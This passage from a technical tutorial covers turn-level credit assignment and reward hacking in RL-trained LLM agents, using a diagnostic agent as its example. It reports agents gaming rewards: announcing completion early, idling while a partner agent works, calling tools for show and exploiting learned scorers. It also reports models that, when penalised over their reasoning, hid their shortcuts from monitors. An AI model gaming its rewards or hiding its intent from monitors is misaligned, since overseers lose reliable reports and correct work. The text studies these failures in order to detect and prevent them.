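4. Train with several widely spaced weights, including zero, and repeat each run if the budget allows. Small steps may show nothing, as when Liu and colleagues halved the length weight. Short trials can also mislead. In their ungated runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, correctness fell early and then recovered, and with GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

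5. Plot each trained agent's accuracy on held-out cases against its turns or testing costs. Total reward is no use for this comparison, because its scale changes with the weights. Discard any agent that another one beats on one measure and at least equals on the other, then use the exchange rates from step 1 to choose among the rest.

Both measures need enough data to be reliable. Hu and colleagues plot the share of programs that pass every test against the share of passing programs that run faster than a reference solution. Their smallest model scores highest on speed, at 67.9%, but it solved only about nine of the 228 problems, so that end of the curve is based on very few programs.

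On AIME, gated GDPO with a length weight of 1 reached 57.7% accuracy, with 12.3% of answers over the limit. The gated versions with lower weights were no more accurate and produced far more long answers, so a designer can discard them. Ungated GDPO with a weight of 0.25 remains an option, with 54.7% accuracy and 3.9% of answers over the limit. The gated version with a weight of 1 is 3.0 points more accurate but has 8.4 points more over-length answers, so it is the better choice if the designer values one point of accuracy more than avoiding 2.8 points of over-length answers.

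## Giving credit to single turns

Even with well-chosen weights, GRPO gives every turn of a rollout the same advantage. Suppose the agent asks the patient with abdominal pain where the pain began, asks about fever, orders a blood count, a urine test and a CT scan that shows a swollen appendix, and then wrongly answers "gastroenteritis". The first five turns were good, but if half the rollouts in the group reached the right diagnosis, this one gets an advantage of −1, and the update makes all six turns less likely.

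Turn-level credit scores each turn separately. For illustration, suppose we know how likely the agent is to end with the right diagnosis from each point onward, starting at 50%:

| Turn | Chance of a right diagnosis afterwards | One score per rollout | Credit per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask where the pain began | 55% | −1 | +0.05 |
| Ask about fever | 60% | −1 | +0.05 |
| Order a blood count | 70% | −1 | +0.10 |
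| Order a urine test | 75% | −1 | +0.05 |
| Order a CT scan | 90% | −1 | +0.15 |
| Answer "gastroenteritis" | 0% | −1 | −0.90 |

The credits add up to −0.50, the difference between the final result of 0 and the 50% chance of success at the start. The rollout still counts as a failure, but training makes only the wrong answer less likely.

A single score is right on average. After the scan, the agent reaches the right diagnosis nine times out of ten, so over many rollouts the scan gets +1 far more often than −1. But the score is noisy, and the noise grows with the number of turns. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a right-or-wrong reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than in a single-turn task.

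Averaging can't help when every rollout in a group fails, because GRPO then provides no learning signal, even for a useful scan. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) creates a separate category for failed rollouts in which the agent retrieved a passage containing the answer but still answered wrongly. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) points out that a single score also gives the same credit to a mistake and its later repair.

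### Rewarding the turn that earned it

The most direct method gives each turn its own reward and then adds up the rewards from that turn onward. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, match the reward to the kind of action. A search earns credit if the call works and the results contain the answer, while the final turn earns credit for an exact match with the reference answer. In a rollout of $K$ turns, their variant of GRPO, called MT-GRPO, gives turn $k$ the advantage

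$$A_k = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1} \alpha^{l-k} A^I_l + \alpha^{K-k} A^O.$$

$A^I_l$ compares the reward for turn $l$ with the rewards for other actions tried from the same state. $A^O$ is the usual advantage for the final answer, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, reduces the influence of later turns.

Suppose each of the five good turns in the failed rollout has an $A^I$ of 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the six turns get 0.94, 0.88, 0.75, 0.50, 0 and −1. The scan, the fifth turn, gets 0 because its share of the penalty for the wrong answer cancels its own credit. With $\alpha = 1$, the turns get 1.5, 1.0, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1, so the opening question gets the most only because more good turns follow it.

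Wei and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model that searches once and then answers. It got 33.5% of validation questions right when trained with the search and answer rewards merged into one score, and 50.1% when trained with MT-GRPO. The average score for finding the answer in the search results hardly differed, at 0.37 and 0.39 out of 0.5, so most of the gain came from the answering turn, probably because that turn no longer received credit for a good search. The agent trained only on final answers stopped searching and got nothing right, so it is more a collapsed run than a fair baseline.

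MT-GRPO does not extend easily to longer tasks. Comparing $G$ actions at every turn of a $K$-turn task takes $G^{K-1}$ rollouts, or 3,125 for five actions and six turns. MT-GRPO also requires every rollout in a group to have the same number of turns, so the agent can't learn when to stop.

For longer searches, Wei and colleagues switch to PPO, whose critic makes branching unnecessary. They put each reward on the last token of the turn that earned it, and a 120-billion-parameter judge model scores the intermediate turns. Average accuracy on seven question-answering datasets was 44.7%, compared with 43.2% for PPO with only an outcome reward and 42.9% with all rewards merged at the end. Treating each turn as an independent training example, with its own reward, reduced accuracy to 29.3%. Agents trained this way often earned high intermediate rewards and low final ones.

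### Learning what each turn is worth

A critic can also estimate the chances in the first table, so that turns get credit even without rewards of their own. Before each turn it predicts the reward still to come, $V_k$. If the turn itself earns $r_k$, the surprise is

$$\delta_k = r_k + \gamma V_{k+1} - V_k,$$

and the advantage passes later surprises back to earlier turns:

$$A_k = \delta_k + \gamma\lambda A_{k+1}.$$

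Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\lambda$ controls how much later surprises contribute to a turn's advantage. With $\gamma = 1$, $\lambda = 0$ and an accurate critic, the advantages equal the turn credits in the first table.

*VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets $\lambda$ to 0.95 for turns. Without discounting, the scan in the failed rollout would get 0.15 − 0.95 × 0.90, or −0.71. It would get about +0.25 in the nine rollouts out of ten that end correctly, so its average is still +0.15. A high $\lambda$ therefore brings back much of the noise, but it also limits the damage from a bad critic, because the credit depends more on what happened in the rollout.

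VETTA estimates values for tokens as well as turns. In an order for a CT scan of the abdomen, the word "abdomen" may matter more than the rest. For token $j$ of turn $k$, the combined advantage is

$$A_{k,j} = A^{\text{turn}}_k + \alpha\,\big(A^{\text{token}}_{k,j} - \bar A^{\text{token}}_k\big).$$

Suppose the turn has an advantage of 0.30 and its three tokens have advantages of 0.1, −0.2 and −0.2. Their mean is −0.1. With $\alpha = 1$, the tokens get 0.50, 0.20 and 0.20, which still average 0.30.

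This centring improved results on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. A 1.5-billion-parameter agent succeeded in 72.8% of tasks with the centred formula, compared with 55.0% when Chen and colleagues added the two advantages directly. Using only the token advantages gave 67.4%, and using only the turn advantages gave 59.8%. The critic was the same in all four cases.

The table compares VETTA with other methods on ScienceWorld, which simulates science tasks in text, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Sokoban has one version with sparse rewards and one with extra rewards along the way:

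| Method | Sokoban, sparse | Sokoban, extra rewards | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7% | 60.9% | 38.1% |
| GiGPO | 63.8% | 47.7% | 40.2% |
| PPO with token values | 35.4% | 29.2% | 40.6% |
| PPO with turn values | 78.1% | 78.7% | 50.7% |
| VETTA | 84.9% | 80.7% | 52.2% |

Most of the improvement over ordinary PPO comes from estimating values for turns. Adding token values improves results by another 1.5 to 7 points. Chen and colleagues varied only the random sampling at evaluation and tuned $\alpha$ separately for each benchmark, so the smaller differences may not be reliable. Extra rewards more than doubled GRPO's success on Sokoban, even though GRPO still gave every turn of a rollout the same advantage. A more informative reward can therefore provide some of the benefit of turn-level credit.

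GiGPO is a variant of GRPO that compares actions taken from the same or similar states in different rollouts. It needs neither a critic nor extra branches, but it does need rollouts that share such states. They often do in ALFWorld's simulated households, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 86.1% with GiGPO, compared with 72.8% with GRPO. Free-text consultations probably share states less often. *TreeHCA* (2026) instead branches several continuations from chosen turns and credits each turn according to how its continuations end.

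A full-sized critic adds a lot of computation. On ALFWorld, a 28-layer critic took up 25.6% of each training step. Chen and colleagues kept only the first two layers, which reduced this to 3.8% and raised the success rate.

### Measuring progress towards a known answer

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the critic with a frozen copy of the starting model. After every tool call, the copy computes the probability of the correct answer given the transcript so far. Because the copy is frozen, this measure doesn't shift as the agent learns.

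Let $\bar\ell_k$ be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ tool calls. The remaining gap is $d_k = -\bar\ell_k + 0.1$, and the value of the state is the logarithm of how far the gap has closed:

$$V_k = \log\frac{d_0}{d_k}, \qquad \delta_k = V_{k+1} - V_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

Halving the gap always earns a reward of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Tao and colleagues chose a ratio because a drop from 0.2 to 0.1 removes half the remaining uncertainty, while an equal drop from 5.1 to 5.0 removes almost none.

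If the frozen model's probability for "acute appendicitis" rises from 50% to 90% through the same steps as in the first table, the five information-gathering turns receive credits of 0.13, 0.13, 0.29, 0.16 and 0.64. These credits telescope to 1.35, as entropy credit does over a rollout, but each one applies to its own turn.

A search may return only links, and the evidence appears when the agent opens one. TRACE therefore gives each turn a weighted average of its own $\delta$ and those of the next two turns. If this window reaches the last tool call, the turn also receives a discounted share of the outcome advantage. Tao and colleagues multiply the result by 0.2 and add it to the usual outcome advantage.

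At these settings, the five good turns in our failed rollout get credits of −0.97, −0.96, −1.14, −1.18 and −1.19. TRACE still discourages all of them, and it discourages the last three more than GRPO would, because their credits include the failure twice. If every rollout in the group fails, the outcome advantage is zero and the same turns get small positive credits of 0.03 to 0.13. TRACE can therefore learn from good turns in groups where GRPO learns nothing.

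Tao and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 on synthetic search questions, with up to 60 tool calls per rollout and no supervised warm-up. The main test was BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult searches in a fixed collection of documents. The averages also include three benchmarks on the open web:

| Training | 4B, BrowseComp-Plus | 4B, average | 30B, BrowseComp-Plus | 30B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
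| None | 7.2% | 13.4% | 8.4% | 16.7% |
| GRPO | 30.0% | 29.5% | 36.4% | 32.5% |
| GSPO | 29.7% | 28.2% | 39.7% | 33.3% |
| GiGPO | 27.7% | 26.5% | 33.0% | 29.7% |
| TRACE | 35.6% | 34.0% | 42.6% | 38.1% |

On BrowseComp-Plus, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 28.4 points with turn credit and 22.8 with GRPO using only an outcome reward. Turn credit therefore added 5.6 points, about a fifth of the total gain. For the larger model, it added 6.2 of 34.2 points. Compared with GSPO, which also uses only an outcome reward but limits updates by whole responses instead of tokens, it added only 2.9 points.

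The ablations are single training runs, so differences of a point or two mean little. The smaller model reached 32.4% accuracy when rewarded for raw changes in log-probability and 35.5% when rewarded for the log-ratio. Tripling the weight on turn credit raised accuracy from 33.6% to 35.6%, but the largest weight lowered it to 31.1%. The longest look-ahead gave 28.9%, below plain GRPO. Turn credit also made rollouts lengthen earlier in training, which is a drawback if each turn means another medical test.

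The method needs a short, known answer, such as a diagnosis. Even then, the frozen model scores only one wording, as an exact string match does. Tao and colleagues doubt that the measure suits long or open-ended outputs, which would include a treatment plan. The transcript also contains the agent's own words, so an agent might game this process reward too, by listing likely diseases in a search query to raise the answer's probability.

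### Moving credit within a rollout

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, use turn credit where no correct answer exists. Their agent talks to a simulated user whose distress and trust the simulator updates after every reply. For turn $k$ with reward $r_k$, the advantage is

$$A_k = A^{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,(r_k - \bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average turn reward in that rollout. The second term adds up to zero, so it moves credit between turns without changing the rollout's average. With the credits from the first table and $\alpha = 1$, the scan would get −0.77 and the wrong answer −1.82. If every rollout had failed, they would get +0.23 and −0.82.

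Scores run from −100 for a breakdown to 100 for a good outcome. An 8-billion-parameter model scored −22.4 before training. After training, it scored 22.4 with centred credit, 10.0 without centring and −4.9 without turn rewards. Zhu and colleagues explain that, without centring, a rollout with a high average turn reward gets extra credit on every turn, which interferes with the outcome reward. The same simulator supplied the turn rewards and the final score, which probably raised the model's results, but the model also improved from −23.7 to 16.6 with a different simulator.

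*TAMTRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards each turn of an agent that reads a long document in pieces and rewrites its notes after each one. A second copy of the model sees only the relevant passages from the same piece, and the turn's reward is the probability that this copy gives to the agent's notes, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the final answer is wrong, every turn's reward is 0.

This gated reward gives 0 to all six turns of our failed rollout. The algorithm then normalises the rewards of all turns in the group together. Suppose the group also contains one successful rollout, with five turns that score 0.9 and one turn that scores 0.3. After normalisation, the five good turns get +1.16, the weak turn gets −0.23, and every turn of the failed rollout gets −0.93. TAMTRL can therefore distinguish good turns from weak ones only in successful rollouts.

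Compared with an outcome reward alone, TAMTRL raised average accuracy on seven long-document benchmarks from 37.3% to 39.3% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 40.2% to 43.2% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Adding the turn and outcome rewards instead of multiplying them gave only 19.2% and 38.0%. Using a judge model to score turns also gave slightly lower accuracy than using no turn scores. TAMTRL's turn scores require someone to mark the relevant passages in every training document.

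### When one final score is enough

Sometimes crediting particular turns makes training worse. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, trained agents on retail customer-service tasks in which a program checks the final state of a database. They used the same rollouts for every method and compared the agents after a single update, so the only differences were in the reward and how they distributed it:

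| Training reward | Score on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| No training | 52.2% |
| Right or wrong, same for all turns | 48.4% |
| Graded final score, same for all turns | 56.3% |
| Graded score, concentrated on turns with visible progress | 51.0% |
| Graded score, concentrated on random turns | 51.3% |

Crediting the turns with visible progress worked no better than crediting random turns. To exchange an order, the agent has to look up the customer, the order and the replacement before it changes the database. The checker detects only database changes, so these necessary lookups got no credit, and in 98% of rollouts all the visible progress fell on one turn, although success took five to eight tool calls.

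A graded score with three levels kept 96% of the full graded score's advantage over right-or-wrong marking. Wei and colleagues give each turn the sum of the rewards still to come. This method worked about as well as spreading credit evenly, because the lookups then shared in the later reward.

TRACE avoids this problem because it can measure the value of a lookup and keeps the outcome advantage on every turn. But its measure is still only a proxy for what a turn contributed. Zhang shows that the same transcripts and outcomes can be consistent with an action having helped or harmed. To find out which, a designer would have to restore the state before the scan, continue with and without it, and compare the diagnoses. This is possible with a simulated patient, but it multiplies the number of rollouts. Zhou and colleagues recommend a check that takes much less compute, shuffling the credits among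 the turns to see whether training gets worse.

One final score is probably enough if rollouts are short, most groups contain both successes and failures, and the score gives credit for partial success. DiagAgent roughly meets these conditions. After its warm-up, it diagnosed 36.1% of cases correctly, so if rollouts were independent, all five would fail in about 11% of groups. Its score for choosing tests can still distinguish between the rollouts in those groups. TRACE's smaller model had an accuracy of 7.2% before training, so under the same assumption all eight rollouts would fail in about 55% of groups, and each rollout could run to 60 tool calls. Turn-level credit is much more likely to be worth adding in that case.

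## Shortcuts agents learn, and how they are caught

However finely an algorithm divides credit among turns, an agent may still find a way to raise its reward without doing the task any better. This is reward hacking. To define it exactly, let $J_R(\pi)$ be the average reward that the training program gives a policy $\pi$, and let $J_U(\pi)$ be the average value of its work to the designer. Training that turns $\pi$ into $\pi'$ has produced reward hacking if

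$$J_R(\pi') > J_R(\pi), \qquad J_U(\pi') \leq J_U(\pi),$$

and if some part of the reward rose without a matching rise in what it should measure.

Nobody can compute $J_U$ directly, so researchers need a substitute. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, use an external benchmark and diagnose hacking when the benchmark score falls while the training score keeps rising. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, counts a run as hacking if the agent exploited a weakness in how the task was set up or checked. These methods can give different results for an agent that copies a correct answer from a file it was not supposed to open. The agent would do well on a benchmark, but Thaman would still count the run as hacking.

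### Three problems that look like hacking

A badly chosen trade-off can satisfy both inequalities without any hacking. If the designer sets the penalty per test too high, the agent learns to give quick, wrong diagnoses, even though the program correctly counts the tests and marks the diagnoses.

An agent that fails to explore gets stuck at a lower reward than it could have earned. When Murphy and Saenz removed high-risk patients from their warm-up examples, the model never tried emergency treatment, so training could not reinforce it.

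The measured reward itself can fall when training is unstable. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran an existing method for training two cooperating agents, and its average reward dropped to zero after 150 steps.

| Problem | Measured reward | Would a good rollout score higher? | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Rises | Not reliably | The faulty measure |
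| Bad trade-off | Rises | No | The weights |
| Failure to explore | Levels off too low | Yes | The examples or the sampling |
| Unstable training | Falls or swings | Yes | The algorithm |

A designer can check the third column before changing anything by writing out the rollout an expert would want and scoring it with the training reward. If that rollout scores higher than the agent usually does, the reward is probably not the cause. In Murphy and Saenz's diagnostic task, the careful work-up would have earned more than committing early, so by this test the premature commitment was mostly a failure to find the best policy.

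### Ending early

*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) describes an agent that learned to declare its tasks finished. The agent, a 7-billion-parameter model, sees simulated phone screens and has to get from one page to another within about a dozen turns. It can click an icon or declare that it has arrived. The stated reward is 1 for reaching the target page and 0 otherwise.

In one training run, the reward climbed quickly while the agent's outputs became much shorter. The reported explanation is that the reward depended mainly on the last turn. Every successful task ends with an announcement, so the agent learned to make that announcement instead of finding its way.

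That explanation must be incomplete, because announcing arrival on the wrong page earns nothing under the stated reward. The program was presumably giving some credit for the announcement itself. The reward that *GUI Exploration Lab* uses for single-turn training can do this. It gives one point each for the type of action, the position of the click, an explanation that matches the action, and correct formatting. An announcement automatically gets the position point because it involves no click, and it gets the explanation point if it mentions the target page. An agent on the wrong page can therefore get at least half the points by announcing that it has reached the target page.

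The remedy was to train mostly on clicks and leave few chances to end the task. Output length then stayed stable and the reward rose gradually. The comparison plots reward and output length, not success on new tasks, so it supports the diagnosis of hacking but doesn't prove it.

A diagnostic agent has to learn when to stop, so a designer can't take away its final answer. The program should still check the state of the world at the end, and never rely on the agent's claim that the work is done.

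### Leaving the work to a partner

In the method that Zhang and colleagues examined, two agents take turns working on a mathematics problem. One plans and monitors, and the other calculates. Both use the same underlying model and share one reward for the final answer. As training went on, the calculating agent began to return blank responses or summaries of what the planner had written.

Zhang and colleagues measured an agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to that agent's turn and recording how much the predictions for the next turn changed. A small change meant the turn had contributed little. The calculating agent's influence fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew.

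The reward had no length term, but the training formula contained a hidden one. It divided each rollout's update by the number of turns $T$, to stop long rollouts from dominating. If $Z_t$ is the update that turn $t$ would otherwise contribute, its actual contribution is

$$g_t = \frac{Z_t}{T}.$$

Suppose two rollouts share their first turn, then diverge, and both reach the right answer, one after two turns and the other after six. If their $Z$ values are equal, the choice that led to the shorter rollout gets three times the weight in training. Training reinforced blank replies because they tended to occur in short rollouts.

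The formula's bias towards few turns comes from successful rollouts. Dividing by a smaller $T$ makes negative updates larger as well as positive ones, so the formula discourages short failures more strongly than long ones. Zhang and colleagues say that it also favours short rollouts among failures because it penalizes them less, but their own theorem implies the opposite.

This was not reward hacking in the strict sense, because returning a blank earned no extra reward. Here are the results on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, for a 7-billion-parameter model:

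| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.0% |
| Standard two-agent training | 74.4% |
| The same, with a prompt against trivial replies | 75.6% |
| Full remedy | 78.4% |

The drop from 75.0% to 74.4% is three problems, so standard training is better described as ineffective than harmful. The full remedy removes the division by $T$, rewards turns that influence what follows, and lets the calculating agent discard its earlier work and restart. On OlympiadBench, another problem set, accuracy was 52.3% with all three changes, 47.9% with the division left in, and 45.3% without the influence reward.

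An agent could earn the influence reward by making a wrong claim that its partner believes, because misleading turns also change what comes next. The shared reward for the final answer has to discourage this.

### Tool calls for show

An agent can also make all the right requests and ignore the results. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this tool-call hacking, which it defines as earning a high reward through correctly formatted calls and correct answers while the reasoning does not depend on what the tools returned. A diagnostic agent does the same when it orders a CT scan and ignores the result. If the scan is on the reference list, a reward for matching that list gives the agent full credit for it, just as it can reward the agent for padding its requests.

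Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent with an existing method that rewards only the answer and the format. The agent had several tools, including web search, a browser for opening pages and a knowledge graph. After training, 94.6% of its tool calls went to web search and 3.2% to the browser.

That alone doesn't show reward hacking, since web search might have been enough for most questions. Ma and colleagues' explanation also sounds more like a failure to explore, in which the agent settled on the tool that produced rewards early in training before it had learned to use the others.

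In a second, more telling test, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a search result with the single word "content", and the agent carried on as though the search had succeeded. They present this as a representative example but don't report how often the behaviour occurs.

Their remedy makes the agent declare, after each tool result, whether the result was helpful and which items it used. A declaration in the proper form, citing items that exist, earns 1 point, and any other earns −1. This is easy to satisfy for show, so a further reward tests whether the declaration depends on the evidence. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent calls the real result helpful, and $q'$ the probability after the program has tampered with it:

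$$R_{\text{evidence}} = \begin{cases} q - q' & \text{if the agent called the real result helpful,} \\ q' - q & \text{if it called the real result unhelpful.} \end{cases}$$

In the first case, the program swaps the cited items for irrelevant text. If $q$ drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the agent earns 0.6. In the second case, the program inserts a passage that looks relevant and rewards the agent more if the agent becomes more interested. To save computation, the program tests one turn per rollout.

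The last part of the reward scores the answer. Early in training, this score depends mostly on whether the cited evidence supports the answer, and as accuracy improves, it depends more on whether the answer is correct. Without the score for evidence, training became unstable and often collapsed.

A judge model accepted 67.4% of this agent's answers, averaged over seven question-answering datasets, against 60.2% for the agent with the simpler reward and the same kinds of tools. When Ma and colleagues added a useless tool to a biomedical test, this agent's score fell from 45.6% to 43.9%, while the version of the simpler-reward agent trained with fewer tools fell from 38.9% to 31.8%. This agent also had warm-up training on examples from GPT-5, which may account for some of the difference.

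The evidence reward still depends only on what the agent says about a result, so an agent could learn to judge its evidence accurately but still answer from memory. The inserted passage is also fabricated and may be false, so the second case rewards the agent for being persuaded by plausible text. For medical use, I would rather reward a change in the diagnosis than a change in the verdict.

### Learned scorers

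Some qualities, such as good counselling, have no reference answer. Designers can train a reward model on human preferences, so that it predicts which of two replies a person would choose. Baldo and colleagues used one trained on the judgements of clinical psychologists, and trained a 35-billion-parameter model against it for 200 steps. MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, served as the outside measure:

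| Training reward | Best MindEval score | Final MindEval score | Reward model's score near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |

The model that scored higher was the worse counsellor, and its replies had become repetitive. The share beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and many replies asked several questions at once, as ResidencyRL's agent also did. These habits are a fault only because the model repeats them with everyone.

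The remedy is a list of penalties that grows during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores, looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour, and can add a penalty to the list. A smaller judge model then checks every new reply, and each penalty that applies subtracts 0.5:

$$R = R_{\text{model}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties that apply}).$$

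If a habit disappears, its penalty leaves the list.

The figures above come from training on one reply at a time, where the reward model's input doesn't show the agent repeating itself across a conversation. Baldo and colleagues therefore also tried multi-turn training, in which the agent wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient and its reward was their average score. The reward model's input now included every earlier "Okay", which might have led it to score the habit lower. But MindEval scores still rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing, and several of the same habits returned. With the evolving penalties, MindEval scores stayed high.

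In the multi-turn version, however, a rollout loses 0.5 for each kind of fault no matter how often it occurs, so an agent that has stacked its questions in one reply can do the same in the other three without further penalty.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the scorer by training a new reward model on the original 30,000 pairs plus about 15,000 that contrasted clean replies with faulty ones. The agent hacked the new model too, mostly through different habits. The two reward models were about equally accurate on test pairs, at 78.5% and 78.6%, so a good test score is weak evidence that a scorer will hold up once an agent starts optimizing against it.

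Most of the improvement was in style. At the end of training, the penalties raised the score for natural, unformulaic communication from 2.52 to 3.66, but raised the score for clinical accuracy only from 3.54 to 3.73. The method also finds only habits the agent already shows, so some reward hacking has to happen before training can discourage it.

### Monologues in a simulated hospital

*Healthcare AI GYM for Medical Agents* (2026) reports that in several training runs, agents that had consulted tools over many turns drifted towards long single-turn monologues. At first sight, this decay looks like reward hacking. The environment has 135 tools and more than 3,600 tasks in ten clinical areas, and its reward combines accuracy, procedure, safety, format and coherence.

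The clearest figures come from runs that added self-distillation, in which the model also learns to imitate a teacher, usually an earlier copy of itself. In one version, the teacher was periodically replaced with the current model, and accuracy fell from 56.9% to 49.3% while the average number of turns fell from 7.65 to 5.52. In another, the teacher changed slowly and received hints about whether the answer was right. Accuracy held at 54.5% for a while, but responses kept growing until 91.7% of them hit the length limit, and accuracy fell to 49.0%.

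This was instability more than reward hacking. An agent hacking the reward would have earned more of it through its monologues, but accuracy fell along with the number of turns, and changing the teacher changed how training failed. Plain GRPO in the same environment did not collapse. It reached 62.0% accuracy, up from 52.6% before training, although its response lengths swung between 7,700 and 10,800 tokens. *Healthcare AI GYM for Medical Agents* attributes the collapse to a reward that arrives only at the end and gives no guidance about individual turns. That may be why the agent was vulnerable, but it doesn't mean that monologues earned more reward.

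The full remedy combined the slowly changing teacher and the hints with a reward that falls as responses approach the length limit. Interaction length held steady at 7.0 to 7.4 turns. Accuracy reached 61.1%, slightly below plain GRPO's best result, so the method's benefit was stability.

The length reward could cause trouble elsewhere, because it applies whether or not the answer is correct. If the maximum is 1 and the minimum is −1, a correct answer at half the length limit scores 0, the same as a wrong answer given immediately. Liu and colleagues' model learned to be brief before it learned to be correct under this kind of reward.

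### Penalizing what an agent writes

Language-model agents usually write out their reasoning before they act, and that text often reveals a shortcut. Penalizing the agent for what it writes can make shortcuts harder to detect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

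The GRPO formula shows how this can happen. Suppose two rollouts take the same shortcut and both would score 1, but one mentions the shortcut in its reasoning and loses 0.5. The advantages are −1 for the rollout that mentions it and +1 for the one that doesn't. This comparison doesn't discourage the shortcut itself, so the update only trains the model not to mention it. A smaller penalty wouldn't help, because with two rollouts the advantages would still be −1 and +1.

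Anyone who judged that run by reading the reasoning would have thought it a success. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had found a similar effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* when they deliberately penalized a model for signs of cheating that a monitor found in its reasoning. The model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating.

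A penalty should therefore depend on what the agent did. The program can count repeated searches, unread results or missing tests from the log without using the agent's reasoning. Penalizing words is fair when the words are themselves actions. A reply to a patient is part of the treatment, so ResidencyRL can penalize invented clinical details, and Baldo and colleagues can penalize formulaic counselling.

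Rewards that score an agent's statements about its own thinking fall in between. Examples are Hsu and colleagues' check on the diagnosis the agent states each turn and the helpfulness verdict in *Proof-of-Use*. In both cases the agent can learn which statement is rewarded. Tampering with the evidence, as Ma and colleagues do, at least tests the statement against something outside the text.

Leaving the reasoning unscored doesn't guarantee that it stays informative. Baldo and colleagues' reward models scored only the final text, but habits from that text also appeared in the reasoning. When they trained a model to write stories, the share of reasoning passages that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. Thaman found that models that expose their reasoning gave an explicit rationale for 72% of their exploits, often presenting them as ordinary efficiency. A monitor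 that reads only the reasoning would miss the other 28%.

### Checks during and after training

The most useful check is to score the agent on what the designer wants, with every bonus and penalty removed. In Baldo and colleagues' experiment, selecting by the reward model's score would have kept the last checkpoint, which scored 3.37 on MindEval. Selecting by MindEval instead gives a checkpoint that scores 3.69. This closes about three quarters of the gap to the final model trained with penalties, without a new reward. The final comparison should then be run on cases that were not used to choose the checkpoint.

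Training reward can rise much more than scores outside training even when an agent isn't hacking the reward. During the screen-navigation agent's main multi-turn run, its average training reward rose from 0.39 to 0.75, while its score on unfamiliar parts of the map rose only from 63.5 to 64.4. The agent had probably learned to navigate the particular pages it trained on, which calls for more varied training tasks rather than a new reward.

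Plotting each part of the reward separately shows which parts are raising the total. It also helps to plot quantities that the reward doesn't include, such as the number of turns, response length and the share of calls to each tool. One of these can drift while the total reward still looks good, as the tool shares did in Ma and colleagues' baseline.

Averages hide failures on rare and severe cases, so those cases need their own score and enough examples. If the agent misses an emergency with probability $p$, the chance that it misses none of $n$ emergencies is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

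$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} \quad \text{for large } n.$$

If an agent misses none of 60 emergencies, its true miss rate could still be about 5%. Murphy and Saenz's diagnostic test set has two high-risk patients, so an agent that missed neither could still have a true miss rate of 78%.

Reading rollouts catches problems that nobody thought to measure. Baldo and colleagues' method involves reading 32 rollouts each time. If rollouts are independent, a sample of that size has an 81% chance of including a habit that occurs in 5% of them, but only a 28% chance if the habit occurs in 1%. It makes sense to focus on rollouts with positive advantages, since training is about to make those more common.

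Changing the judge shows whether the agent has learned to score well with one particular judge. In Baldo and colleagues' main results, the same language model judged MindEval and wrote the penalties, which could have favoured their method. When they repeated the scoring with a different judge, Kimi K3, the final scores were 3.54 without penalties and 4.06 with them, so the advantage doesn't depend on the original judge.

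Changing the simulator is harder to interpret. *GUI Exploration Lab* tested its multi-turn agent on altered screens:

| Change to the screens | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.3% |
| Extra icons | 44.6% |
| Icons moved | 42.8% |
| Different pictures on the icons | 34.2% |
| Different names for the icons | 32.7% |

The agent's performance fell most when the icons it had learned changed in appearance or name. This shows that it relied on memorized knowledge, as did agents trained by imitation. A changed test can also make a competent agent appear incapable. The agents trained in Healthcare AI GYM got nothing right when limited to one turn, because they submit answers through a tool call that they never reached.

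For a diagnostic agent, changing the evidence would be a better test than changing the whole simulator. The tester replaces the CT report with a normal one and lets the agent continue. If it still answers "appendicitis" with the same confidence, it did not base its diagnosis on the scan.

### Hardening the environment

Thaman measured how well removing opportunities for shortcuts stops agents from taking them. The benchmark gives agents multi-step jobs with files and code, such as cleaning data or finding the cause of a fault in a log. Each job has an honest solution and some natural shortcuts, such as skipping a required step or finding the answer in files left over from grading. A separate program recomputes the correct result where the agent can't reach it, and a set of rules searches the log of each run for exploits. A manual check of 50 flagged runs and 50 others found three false alarms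 and no missed exploits.

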